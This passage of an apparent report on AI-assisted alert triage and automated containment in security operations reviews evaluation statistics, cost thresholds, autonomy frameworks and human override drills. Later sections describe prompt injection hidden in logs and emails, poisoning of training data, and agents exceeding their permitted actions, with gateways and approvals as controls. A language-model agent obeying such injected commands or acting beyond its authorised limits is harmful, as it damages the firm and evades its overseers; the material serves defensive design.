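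Silent trials measure false positives well because harmless events are plentiful, but they measure missed attacks badly because successful attacks are rare. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied knew of 11 successful attacks in roughly four years of alert data. At that rate, if attacks arrive at random, a month-long trial has about a four in five chance of containing no successful attack. The SOC's investigations after an attack took 53 days on average, so a firm that scores its trial the day after it ends will count some attacks as harmless events. A silent trial also can't show how people would respond to the system's actions, such as how many staff would call the help desk on the first morning.

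Simulated attacks can fill part of the gap, but a fixed set of them only measures how well the detector resists attackers who don't adapt. Real attackers can change their behaviour until the detector scores it as harmless. They may also try to influence the training data so that the model learns to treat hostile activity as normal. A language-model agent may also follow instructions that outsiders have written into the logs and messages it reads.

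In a useful test, a team of authorized attackers works over several rounds, learns after each one what the system caught, and adapts. The firm should report the detection rate from the last round, when the testers know the system best. The firm also needs to control who can add or relabel training examples, and to keep a protected set of test cases that never enters training. A model that has learned something it shouldn't have may do visibly worse on that set than the previous version. The set can reveal only manipulation that affects cases like those in it.

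Ndichu and colleagues found that adversarial evaluation is rare. They single out one exception, R-CAID, a detector that analyses the chain of events leading to an alert. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hostile event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, fell from 0.99 to 0.94 when the attackers knew how it worked. The loss at the one threshold a firm actually uses could be much larger, because AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce more false alarms than a security operations centre could handle.

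### How well language models sort alerts

Language-model agents are newer to triage, and their results vary widely. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) divided the work among several agents. One decides what kind of investigation an alert needs, others query the firm's systems for evidence, and the last weighs the evidence and writes a report. The system escalates the alert if any investigation finds cause for concern. The researchers tested the system on data from investigations in working SOCs and compared it with a single agent that had the same tools.

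The team of agents raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are high. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but Wei and colleagues calculated it on the alerts that a system had classed as needing no action. This rate is therefore different from f in the formula above and is unsuitable for predicting precision. The team took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent.

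The most informative study so far is *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026). They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a working log system. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time and had to decide what else to look up before escalating or dismissing it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. The researchers tested five common ways of organising the model, and all did badly. The simplest, a single pass with at most three searches, did best but still missed 40% of the attack alerts. The worst missed 70%.

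The transcripts suggest why. An agent that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. It apparently treated a failure to find evidence as evidence that nothing was wrong, although it might just have searched in the wrong place. Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One self-checking method corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132.

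Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to fix these faults. One agent gathers evidence and gives a verdict. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, challenges the verdict, and a third decides. The third agent can request more evidence, and it may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was thorough enough to justify closing the case. On the same alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. The debate between agents may not account for most of the gain. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, the first agent alone reached an F1 of 0.917, against 0.952 for the full system, and the difference was not statistically significant.

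The make-up of the test also matters. Two web-server rules, both triggered by faulty requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A two-line script that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have beaten AIDA, catching 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives, though nobody could have written it without already knowing which alerts were attacks. Badly written software also sends faulty requests, and the test gives almost no evidence of whether AIDA could tell those from an attack. Of the five attack alerts from other rules or stages of the attack, AIDA missed all three from service scanning and one of the two from an attempt to gain higher privileges.

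A second recording gives better evidence because its attacks are more varied, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA identified 19 of its 20 attack alerts, with two false positives. Results depend heavily on the underlying model. When five openly available models were tested in place of GPT-4.1, AIDA's F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.95, and the best of the five was one of the smallest. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current models may do better. A deployer that changes the model should still repeat the test.

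Other results are harder to interpret. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested 11 models on 135 triage cases. GPT-5 scored 98% and 97.1% on the two sets of alerts, but half the alerts in one set were attacks. A system that caught 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless alerts would have a precision of 98% on such a set. In a SOC where one alert in 10,000 is real, its precision would be about 0.5%. Lazer and colleagues report that a language model triaged all six invented alerts correctly, where a simple set of rules missed one, but this test only demonstrates that the software runs.

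At the other extreme, *CT0* (2026) tested a security model on 1.59 million alerts, grouped by machine, type and time. When limited to forwarding a quarter of the groups, the model kept only 6.0% of those linked to an attack. Ranking groups by their number of alerts kept 42.4%, and random selection would have kept about 25%. The model was given little more than each alert's type and a rough count, whereas AIDA could search the surrounding records. These results suggest that access to context matters a great deal in triage, and that deployers should always test an expensive model against a crude method.

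Evidence from live use is scarce. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that ran for six months in a security operations center (SOC) operated by the security company Sophos. The system is a classifier, not a language model, and it learns from analysts' past decisions to predict whether they would investigate an alert. It processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them automatically, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. But the SOC labels any alert that nobody investigates as harmless, so an attack that both the analysts and the system overlook counts as a correct dismissal. The 1.36% therefore measures disagreement with analysts, and the true miss rate could be higher.

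Ndichu and colleagues found that only nine of their 87 core studies used real SOC data or a live deployment, and only one tested the same method in more than one environment. They advise readers to treat published results as upper bounds, because most studies use benchmarks that don't capture the full complexity of a SOC. Laboratory studies are still useful for finding out how systems fail. For example, agents have been found to mistake an empty search for an all-clear, and any deployer can check its own logs for this error. Error rates don't carry over to other deployments, because they depend on the mix of alerts and the share that are real. AIDA's figures, applied to 100,000 alerts of which ten are real, would give about 1,180 escalations, with nine or ten real ones among them. That would greatly reduce the analysts' workload, but over 99% of the escalations would be false alarms, which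 is too many to justify isolating machines automatically.

### Estimating the attacks that nobody noticed

Once a system is running, a firm can estimate how many attacks it misses by planting simulated ones and counting how many the system catches. If it catches all of 50 planted attacks, the firm can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 6% of attacks of that kind. By the statistical rule of three, when n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. Supporting a claim that the system misses fewer than 1% of attacks therefore takes about 300 simulated attacks without a miss. Those attacks have to differ from one another, because copies of the same attack are not independent trials.

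Simulated attacks test the whole chain from the first event to the final decision, so they can reveal when an attack raises no alert. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues compared with the alert data, four could not have been detected from the network alerts, so reviewing dismissed alerts would not have found them. Simulated attacks are limited because testers plant the attacks they can think of, and the developers probably thought of those too.

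The other method is to take a random sample of dismissed alerts and have analysts investigate them properly. To avoid automation bias, the analysts shouldn't see the system's verdict. If they find no real attacks in the sample, the table gives the largest plausible share of real attacks among all dismissed alerts, at 95% confidence. It assumes each alert takes five minutes to investigate.

| Dismissed alerts reviewed, none real | Real attacks could still be up to | Analyst time |
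|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 hours |

Suppose a SOC receives a million alerts a month, of which 100 are real, and its triage system catches 90. The SOC doesn't know about the other ten. It reviews 3,000 dismissed alerts, which takes 250 hours, and finds no real attacks. That result is consistent with up to 1,000 missed attacks, so as far as the SOC can tell, the system's detection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. A manager who reported "3,000 alerts checked, no errors found" would be accurate but would give readers almost no information about how many attacks the system misses.

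Sampling where mistakes are likely is far more efficient than sampling at random. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) explains that plain random samples waste effort when the cases of interest are very rare. Its method concentrates on the most informative examples, then corrects for the uneven sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) applies similar ideas to checking a classifier after launch.

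In the example, suppose that eight of the ten missed attacks are among the 10,000 dismissed alerts that scored just below the threshold. If analysts review a random 2,500 of those alerts, they will find two attacks on average. Each alert had a one in four chance of being selected, so the analysts count each attack they find as four, which gives an average estimate of eight for this group. A random sample of 2,500 from all dismissed alerts would have contained 0.025 attacks on average, so analysts would almost always have found none.

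Without the correction, the firm would think that nearly one dismissed alert in a thousand is an attack. But the other 990,000 dismissed alerts still need their own sample, and a small one proves very little about them. The system rated these alerts the least likely to be attacks, and an attacker who has learned how it works will try to make their attacks land in this group.

A second triage system of a different design can help search that group. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, the best of the five basic methods missed 91 attack alerts, but 65 of those were escalated by at least one of the other four. Reviewing the alerts on which the methods disagreed would therefore have uncovered most of the attacks the best method missed. All five methods missed the remaining 26, so agreement between systems is weak evidence that an alert is harmless.

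The clerk's employer, a small manufacturer, can't plant 300 attacks or spend 250 hours a month checking dismissed alerts. Its vendor could do both across all its customers and publish the results, along with the number and kinds of attacks it planted and how it chose which dismissed alerts to review. The manufacturer could then plant a handful of attacks, mainly to find out whether its logs reach the detector.

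## Deciding what an automated response may do without approval

The base rate and a detector's error rates determine the probability that an alarm is real. Before letting a system act on an alarm without approval, a firm also has to estimate how much harm a mistaken action would do and how much loss a correct one would prevent.

### The probability at which acting pays

Let p be the probability that an event is an attack. C is the cost of a mistaken action, such as the work lost when the system isolates a healthy laptop. L is the loss that a correct action averts, minus any disruption that the action causes even when it is correct. A system that acts saves L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain is

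pL − (1 − p)C

The gain is positive when pL is greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides turns this into p(C + L) > C, so the system should act when

p > C / (C + L)

Chowdhury and Tanvir's rule for raising alarms has the same form. But a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a mistaken action can do almost any amount of harm. The table shows the calculation for three invented cases.

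| Machine to isolate | Cost of a mistake (C) | Loss averted (L) | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Payment server | $400,000 | $2 million | 17% |
| Payment server with a rehearsed five-minute reversal | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% |

Isolating a laptop by mistake does so little harm that the firm should isolate one even if the chance that it is compromised is only 1 in 250. The threshold for the payment server is about 40 times as high, because isolating it by mistake stops customers from paying.

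The last two rows describe the same server and the same detector. If an outage costs $4,000 a minute, a mistaken isolation costs $400,000 when it lasts 100 minutes and $20,000 when staff reverse it in five. Rehearsing the reversal cuts the threshold from 17% to 1%, and few firms could gain as much from a better model. But the 1% threshold holds only if the whole outage lasts five minutes, including the time before anyone notices it. If noticing takes 20 minutes and the reversal takes another five, the mistake costs $100,000 and the threshold is nearly 5%.

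The comparison so far has been between acting and doing nothing. A firm with an analyst on duty can also ask for approval, so acting at once prevents only the damage the attack would do during the wait. Under the exponential model of breakout times, a 15-minute approval comes too late in about 40% of attacks. If a late approval saves nothing and the analyst never approves a mistake, L falls to 0.4L. The threshold rises to 1% for the laptop, 33% for the server, and 2.4% for the server with a rehearsed reversal. Having an analyst on duty is therefore a good reason to let the system do less to the server without approval, but it makes little difference for laptops.

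### What the formula leaves out

A risk score doesn't measure how much disruption an automated response would cause. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), a sponsored article, the automation vendor Tines gives the example of a suspicious service account (one used by a program, not a person) that supports payments. Disabling it might pause a background task or stop customers from buying anything, and the people who run the payment service are the most likely to know which. The security team has to ask them before an attack, because it won't have time during one.

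The formula also requires p to be a probability, and many scores are not. A badly calibrated score of 0.9 can mean a 0.09% chance of an attack, as in the earlier example. That is below even the laptop's threshold, but a firm that read the score as a 90% chance would isolate the payment server. Such errors are hard to detect when thresholds are low. Among 1,000 investigated alerts, a firm would expect four attacks if the true rate were 0.4% and one if it were 0.1%, a difference too small to measure reliably.

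Another assumption is that every mistake costs the same, however many there are. A help desk that can restore one laptop for $200 on a quiet day can't do the same for hundreds of people at once. In the earlier example of AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' triage system, nine or ten of about 1,180 escalations were real attacks. That precision, about 0.8%, is twice the laptop's threshold, so at $200 per mistake the firm should isolate a laptop for every escalation. The mistakes would cost about $235,000 and the correct isolations would save about $485,000. If the average mistake cost a little over $400, though, the policy would lose money, and staff would probably have refused to put up with it by then.

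A single fault can cause mistakes on that scale within minutes. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that an update on 30 April 2026 made Microsoft's security software flag legitimate root certificates as malware. Computers use these certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust, and the error disrupted the lists of trusted certificates on some organisations' Windows machines. The fault was in a signature update rather than an AI agent's judgement of an attack, but a bad model update would spread in the same way.

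Attackers can also provoke the response deliberately. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, tests this idea on Microsoft's automatic containment. Enriquez built a network with 18 accounts and imitated an intruder using several of them. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), the system disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could get into the domain (the group of accounts and machines that a firm manages together).

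The system correctly detected hostile activity, so p was high, but its own response did the damage. Better detection wouldn't have prevented this. The formula gives the wrong answer when the attacker wants containment, because it assumes that the attacker wants to avoid it.

### Turning the formula into operating limits

A firm cannot estimate C and L for each alert, so it has to decide in advance what the system may do and add some restrictions that apply whatever the score. The accounts clerk's employer might first rank actions by how easily staff can reverse them and how many people a mistake would affect.

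| Action | Reversal | Reach of a mistake | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a step-up check | The user passes it | One person, for half a minute | Act alone at any time |
| Isolate an office laptop | Minutes | One employee | Act alone, up to five an hour |
| Suspend an office account | Minutes, once someone confirms who is calling | One employee and the colleagues who depend on her | Act alone, up to five an hour |
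| Kill a suspicious program | The contents of its memory are gone | One machine, and perhaps the only evidence | Ask an analyst |
| Isolate the production server | Unknown until staff rehearse it | The whole factory | Ask an analyst and the factory manager |
| Revoke every employee's access | Hours or days | Everyone | Ask two senior people |

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) counts an action as reversible only if the AI can undo every change in the same system, using authority it already has. Restoring a saved copy doesn't count, because someone had to make the copy beforehand. Isolating a laptop passes because the AI can reconnect it. Killing a program fails because its memory can't be recovered, and quarantining a file fails because the file can only be restored from a saved copy. Reversibility is therefore easy to misjudge, since many people would expect cutting off a whole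 machine to be the more drastic step.

The next limit is a list of assets that the system may not act on without approval. Microsoft's customers can exclude users, devices or ranges of network addresses from automatic containment. The list should include an emergency administrator account, which could have given Enriquez a way back into his test network. Each exclusion adds risk, because the system will not automatically contain an intruder who reaches an excluded machine. Thieves would also want the emergency account, so the firm should keep its password offline and investigate every use of it.

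Time windows matter because both C and L depend on the time of day. At three in the morning, isolating a healthy laptop does almost no harm, because its owner is asleep. Waiting for approval is also most dangerous then, because the analyst may be asleep too. But if the factory runs a night shift and the system isolates the production server by mistake, the server could stay isolated until somebody wakes up. The firm might reasonably give the system more freedom over laptops at night and less over servers. It should also narrow the limits during planned changes, when legitimate work can look like an attack.

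Caps on actions per hour limit the damage from a fault that triggers many actions at once. If a bad update flags 2,000 laptops and somebody notices after two hours, a cap of five an hour means the system will have isolated only ten. The cap would also slow the response to a real outbreak, and an attacker could use it up with five decoys before starting the real attack. The system should therefore call an analyst when it reaches the cap, and the analyst should be able to raise it. Laptops and accounts need separate caps so that decoys of one kind cannot use up the cap for the other.

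Both automated actions and the permission to take them can have expiry dates. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, Microsoft's automatic isolation ends after a set period, and operators can end it sooner. This keeps a forgotten machine from staying isolated indefinitely, but it could reconnect an infected one if nobody has investigated by then. A firm with no weekend staff should find out how long the period is. Zeltser gives each permission an end date, and if nobody renews it, the system has to ask for approval again.

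The firm also needs a way to stop the system, and has to test it. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed framework for governing automated cyber defence, requires at least two independent ways of halting an agent. Enriquez's experiment supports this requirement, because an administrator who can't sign in can't use a stop button. *SecODD* also suspends the agent's authority to act alone if a rehearsed reversal fails or takes too long. Without that rule, the payment server's threshold could stay at 1% for years after the five-minute reversal stopped working. The firm should also decide beforehand whether machines the system has already isolated stay offline after it is stopped.

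### Why an agent's instructions are not enough

A language-model agent can receive its limits as text, such as an instruction never to isolate a server without approval. It reads that text together with logs, emails and web pages, where an intruder can hide commands, which is called prompt injection. An agent may also break a rule with no attacker involved. An agent that obeyed a rule 99.9% of the time and had 10,000 chances a month to break it would do so about ten times a month.

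It is safer to put a separate program, called a gateway, between the agent and the security tools. The agent has no passwords for the tools and can only send the gateway a request, for example to isolate a machine. The gateway looks up the machine in the firm's inventory, checks the calendar of planned changes and counts the isolations in the past hour. It then carries out the request, holds it for a person to review or refuses it. Because the gateway applies fixed rules and never reads the attacker's email, the email's wording can't change how it handles a request.

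The gateway has to get its facts from records that the agent can't edit. If the agent reported whether a machine was a server, an attacker who fooled the agent would also fool the gateway.

Some security products can enforce limits without a separate gateway. In Zeltser's example, a firm removes a phishing-cleanup agent's permission to delete mail permanently, and the email product holds each deletion until a person approves it. An agent that works on several tasks gets a separate identity for each, with only the permissions for that task. It may not ask a more powerful agent to do what it can't do itself. Zeltser warns that few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting others run. If neither software nor a manual check can enforce a limit, he advises giving the agent less authority.

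Giving each agent a narrow job also helps, because each one then has fewer actions available to it. Lazer and colleagues describe a proposal for separate agents that each handle one stage of defence.

External limits can't prevent an agent from misusing the authority it has. An agent that follows a hidden command could still isolate five healthy laptops an hour. Zeltser therefore recommends that when an agent reads untrusted content, a person should approve any action that would be damaging or hard to reverse if mistaken. A firm that needs more autonomy should instead tighten the limits on the agent's reach. But security agents almost inevitably read untrusted content, because intruders leave traces in the logs. Applied strictly, the recommendation would require approval for most containment by agents, so a firm that wants a fast response will have to rely on tight limits.

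### SecODD and the migration that looked like ransomware

SecODD, published by Kang and colleagues in October 2026, adapts a concept from self-driving cars to security. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as dry motorways. The security version has four dimensions, and the table summarises the paper's example for a company's SOC.

| Dimension | Within the agent's authority | Outside it |
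|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines not used in production, test identities | Production identity roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Response | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy across several organisations |

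The domain is a subset of A × T × D × P, the set of all combinations of an asset class, a time window, a data level and a permitted response. Four asset classes, three time windows, three data levels and seven responses would give 252 combinations. The firm approves combinations, which is more precise than approving four separate lists. For example, it might let the agent isolate a laptop with internal data on an ordinary afternoon but not during a migration.

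The domain can also expand in an emergency. In the researchers' example, a severe ransomware warning together with fresh proof of the system's state temporarily allows the agent to isolate production machines, which it normally may not touch. This exception is useful in a real attack, but Enriquez's imitation intruder also produced a severe warning, so a firm that adopts such an exception should set especially tight limits on it.

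An agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, s0, it proposes actions and a person approves them. In s1 it acts alone, but only in ways that staff can reverse within a set time. In s2 it may take high-impact actions that the firm has authorised beforehand, and somebody must review them afterwards. In s3 it is halted and keeps only minimal authority. Alarms, human overrides and failed updates can change the agent's state.

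The framework assigns duties to the first three states through three tiers. An advisory product (T1) needs only ordinary AI governance. A product that takes reversible actions (T2) also needs a risk assessment, logs, and ways to override it and reverse its actions. A product that takes high-impact actions, such as revoking credentials (T3), needs all of this plus formal authorisation, independent validation and proof that someone can pay for the damage. Kang and colleagues also specify what evidence each party must keep so that investigators can establish who was responsible.

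In an invented false alarm used to test the framework, a T2 agent detects software renaming large numbers of files on an important application server, as ransomware does when it encrypts them. The agent isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the identity that its software uses. The renaming is part of an approved migration, and isolating the server interrupts a service that customers use. The incident passes three of the four checks, because the logs are complete, a person could have intervened in time and the reversal works. It fails the check on the domain, because nobody had entered the migration there.

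The researchers mainly blame the deploying firm, which had not passed on its schedule of changes. They would have the agent go back to only giving advice whenever information about planned changes is missing. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspend the agent's authority if it keeps making the same mistake on the same class of important machines.

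The cost formula leads to a similar result. Suppose that mass renaming on the payment server means ransomware 30% of the time on an ordinary day but only 0.1% of the time during a migration. With a threshold of 17%, the system should act on an ordinary day and wait during a migration. The time window gives the system information that its score doesn't include. But an intruder who knows the schedule could attack during a migration, so the firm should have an analyst watching then.

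Kang and colleagues' example is inconsistent with their framework. They list freezing a software identity on a critical workload as a typical high-impact action, which belongs to s2 and T3, but the agent in the example freezes one while in s1, the state for reversible actions. The domain check still catches the incident. But if the framework's designers can put an action in the wrong state, a busy security team probably will too, so the gateway should classify actions by a fixed list.

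Kang and colleagues evaluated SecODD on paper by applying their rules to two hypothetical failures, and they call the pass and fail marks illustrative. They took no measurements in a working SOC, so nobody yet knows whether it would prevent false isolations or how many real attacks would spread while an agent was limited to giving advice.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Zeltser's matrix, published in August 2026, is simpler. It is a table with one row for each security task in which a mistake by the AI would cause serious damage or be hard to reverse. Each row records how much the AI may do, who is accountable for it, where a person approves or reverses its actions, what could still go wrong, and when the permission comes up for review.

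The matrix divides actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and assigns each a level of autonomy. At L0 (Manual), a person does everything. At L1 (Advisory), the AI recommends and a person acts. At L2 (Supervised), the AI acts after a person approves. At L3 (Conditional), it acts alone within set limits. At L4 (Independent), it acts alone and a person audits it afterwards. In a summary for the SANS Institute, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest increase in authority, because the AI no longer needs approval for each action.

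His sample row on isolating machines starts at L2, where an analyst approves each isolation and a more senior person approves any that involves a server or more than five workstations. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the agent may move to L3 and isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval, but only on high-confidence detections. Two false isolations in a quarter signal that it should return to L2.

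Both frameworks borrow from self-driving cars, and both limit the agent according to the action. SecODD describes the circumstances better because its definition includes time windows and data sensitivity. Zeltser's matrix classes isolating a laptop and isolating a server as "writes" and distinguishes them only in the notes on who must approve. Zeltser pays more attention to how authority changes. An agent earns authority, loses it after mistakes, and keeps it after a model change only if it is justified again. A small manufacturer could fill in three rows of the matrix within a week, then use SecODD's four dimensions to check for gaps.

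The values in the sample row are invented, but they show how easily a firm could count only one kind of error. By the cost formula, two false isolations of laptops cost $400. A firm that isolates 500 machines a quarter would reach the limit of two with an error rate of only 0.4%. The row has no trigger for attacks that spread while an analyst was deciding what to do. One such attack could cost far more than $400, so a firm that copies the row should add that trigger.

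### Successes and misfires in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft, which sells automatic containment, has published several accounts of it working. In one, a user at the direct-selling company QNET opened a malicious file. Microsoft says two detectors reacted in the same second, and the system decided to isolate the machine 102 seconds later and finished 26 seconds after that, for a total of 128 seconds from the first serious alert. The intruder got no further, but the file had already fetched more malicious code before that alert. Microsoft suggests that a person might have been too slow to prevent the theft of credentials, which is plausible but impossible to check.

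Microsoft says it isolates only workstations, and only when its verdicts reach 99% precision. This is far more cautious than the cost formula, which recommends isolating a $200 laptop when the chance of an attack reaches 0.4%. A threshold of 99% for each device would make sense only if a mistaken isolation cost 99 times as much as a missed attack. Precision is an average, so the least certain isolations may fall well below 99%, but the gap is still huge. Microsoft is probably this cautious because customers notice a wrong isolation and blame the company, but rarely hear of an attack that a lower threshold would have stopped.

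Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes an attack on a small or medium-sized manufacturer by criminals using Akira ransomware. Microsoft Defender detected them extracting passwords from many machines and contained the account they were using. The attackers still obtained a domain administrator's credentials, possibly through machines that Defender didn't cover. Microsoft says further automatic action helped contain the attack. The gap in coverage may have mattered more than the speed of the response.

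Microsoft also offers a feature that predicts which accounts an attacker will target next and restricts them in advance. Microsoft says it can protect administrators' accounts this way. The feature restricts an account before anybody has misused it, and the probability that an attacker will target that account is lower than the probability that an attack is under way. Restricting an administrator is also very disruptive.

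CSO Online describes an incident that Enriquez saw in the spring of 2025, in which a user typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The containment worked, but the analysts didn't realise that their own software had done it. They mistook the spreading restrictions for an attack and called in the security leadership. The firm would have avoided this emergency if the system had clearly reported each action and the reason for it.

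These accounts are too few and too carefully chosen to give a success rate. Vendors have little reason to publish their mistakes, and none of the accounts gives the number of healthy machines the software isolated over the same period. They do show that automatic containment can stop a real intruder within minutes, and Enriquez's experiment shows that without limits it can lock out a whole organisation.

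### The dispute over wider autonomy

Security teams already trust AI more to detect attacks than to stop them. In the Tines survey of 70 practitioners, 64% used AI for detection and 26% for containment, and 91% planned to give it more autonomy in 2027. Tines sells security automation software and the sample is small, but the gap between detection and containment is large enough to take seriously.

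The argument for more autonomy is mainly about speed. Aubley (2026), chief executive of Sevii, writes in *Autonomous AI Defense* that it is time "to take AI off the leash". He promotes a category of products he calls autonomous defense and remediation. *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold*, from the security software vendor Palo Alto Networks, also calls for operations driven by autonomous agents. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, calls a 20-minute approval an eternity against an autonomous attacker. The complaint is reasonable, because under the exponential model about half of the intruders who spread would have done so within 20 minutes of getting in.

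Aubley's own figure, that defenders give attackers an average head start of 241 days, supports his case less well, because approvals that take 20 minutes can't explain a delay of eight months. Most of the delay must come from the time taken to notice the attack and finish dealing with it, and a system that acts instantly on alerts doesn't help when an attack triggers no alert.

The Information Security Forum's *Why we can't let AI take the wheel of cyber defense* recommends human approval as the default for any AI that can act on a firm's systems. Sublime Security, a security vendor, says no AI should have full autonomy from the start, whatever its seller promises. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO Online that attackers can turn unconfigured containment tools against administrators' accounts and delay the response. SANS sells security training, so it too stands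 to gain if firms decide these tools need skilled people. Dave Chismon of the NCSC, who has no product to sell, wants a person to answer for each defensive action.

The two sides of the debate over automated response are closer than their slogans suggest. Hardly anyone would make an analyst approve every laptop isolation or let an agent shut down a payment system without approval. In SC Media's *How autonomous defense and remediation stands up to AI cyber threats*, Aubley calls for a response "without a human in the loop", but he also wants people to approve the isolation of high-value systems. The Information Security Forum accepts that automated containment can save a firm in the first seconds of an attack, and Ullrich thinks such containment matters most to organisations with too few security staff. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed* argues that systems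 should act alone only in a specific class of decisions where speed is decisive, and that people should keep making most of the others.

Microsoft and the Information Security Forum disagree about what should happen when a firm has made no decision. Microsoft told CSO Online that customers should leave automatic containment on and exclude particular users or devices where necessary, because opting out "materially increases risk". The Information Security Forum wants a person in the loop by default. This choice affects many firms. Zeltser cites a SANS survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

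For laptops and single office accounts, Microsoft's default is better, provided the firm sets a cap and protects its emergency account. A mistake there does little harm, and a firm without a written policy probably has no analyst on duty overnight. For servers and administrators' accounts, requiring approval is the better default until staff have rehearsed a reversal. In the payment server example, the rehearsal did more to justify automatic action than any plausible improvement in the detector would have.

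Many ordinary servers and service accounts fall between these, and few firms know C or L for them. A firm can estimate both from its own records if it logs how long each approval took, whether the attack spread in the meantime, and how long each mistaken isolation lasted. After a year, it could use these estimates to set limits for these systems and rely much less on a vendor's opinion.

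## Giving human reviewers the time and information to intervene

A firm that requires an analyst to approve isolating a production server relies on that analyst to notice when the system is wrong. This works only if the analyst sees the request while a refusal can still change the outcome, understands it well enough to disagree, has the authority to stop the isolation, and sometimes uses that authority.

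An overseer can understand a request only if the relevant information is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Suppose the system asks to suspend the accounts clerk because she has signed in from abroad on a new laptop. Her travel booking would settle whether the sign-in is legitimate, but an analyst who can't open the travel system can only guess. Kang and colleagues want each request to list the affected assets, the system's uncertainty, the consequences of the action and whether staff can reverse it. It would also help to include the best evidence that the action is a mistake, since an analyst who sees only reasons to suspend the clerk has little basis for disagreeing.

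Analysts may also have good reasons not to use their authority to override the system. If a manager judges them by how many cases they close, spending twenty minutes on a doubtful one makes them look slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that staff with such targets face no career penalty for overriding the system.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgement is not an overseer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests finding such reviewers by comparing how often they override the system with how often the system is known to be wrong. If one request in ten is mistaken, an analyst who has approved the last 60 has almost certainly approved at least one mistake, because the chance that all 60 were correct is about 0.2%.

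### Estimating override latency from logs and drills

Kang and colleagues turn override latency, the time a qualified person needs to stop or reverse an action, into a probability that a firm can audit:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ_O | s, t]

Here s is the agent's control state, meaning how much it may currently do alone, and t is the time of the action. The limit τ_O is the longest override latency the firm can accept, which depends on the harm. In the earlier payment server example, the low threshold for isolating the server held only if the whole outage lasted no more than five minutes, so τ_O would be five minutes. For the clerk's account, it could be an hour.

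The simplest way to estimate P_int is to stage mistaken actions without warning and count how many of them staff reverse in time. Suppose a firm with a limit of 15 minutes runs 20 drills in office hours and 20 at night. Staff succeed in 19 of the daytime drills and 11 of the night ones, so P_int is about 95% by day and 55% by night. Combining the drills would give 75%, which is too low for the day and too high for the night.

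Kang and colleagues would pass a firm on this point if the 95th percentile of its override latency is within τ_O, though they treat that as an adjustable default. This is equivalent to requiring a P_int of at least 95% only if the firm counts unanswered alarms as failures. A firm that measures only answered alarms could pass even if a third of all its alarms go unanswered. Running only a few drills also leaves P_int uncertain. With 19 successes in 20 drills, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. To be 95% confident that P_int is at least 95%, a firm needs 59 consecutive successful drills.

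Logs from normal operation supply more data at less cost. Kang and colleagues suggest using records of when staff acknowledged alarms, whether the override channel was working and who was on call. But an acknowledgement shows only that somebody noticed the alarm. An analyst can acknowledge it from bed and still need half an hour to work out what has happened. Records of real overrides are also biased toward obvious mistakes, because staff don't override mistakes they haven't recognised. Drills should therefore include mistaken actions that look reasonable.

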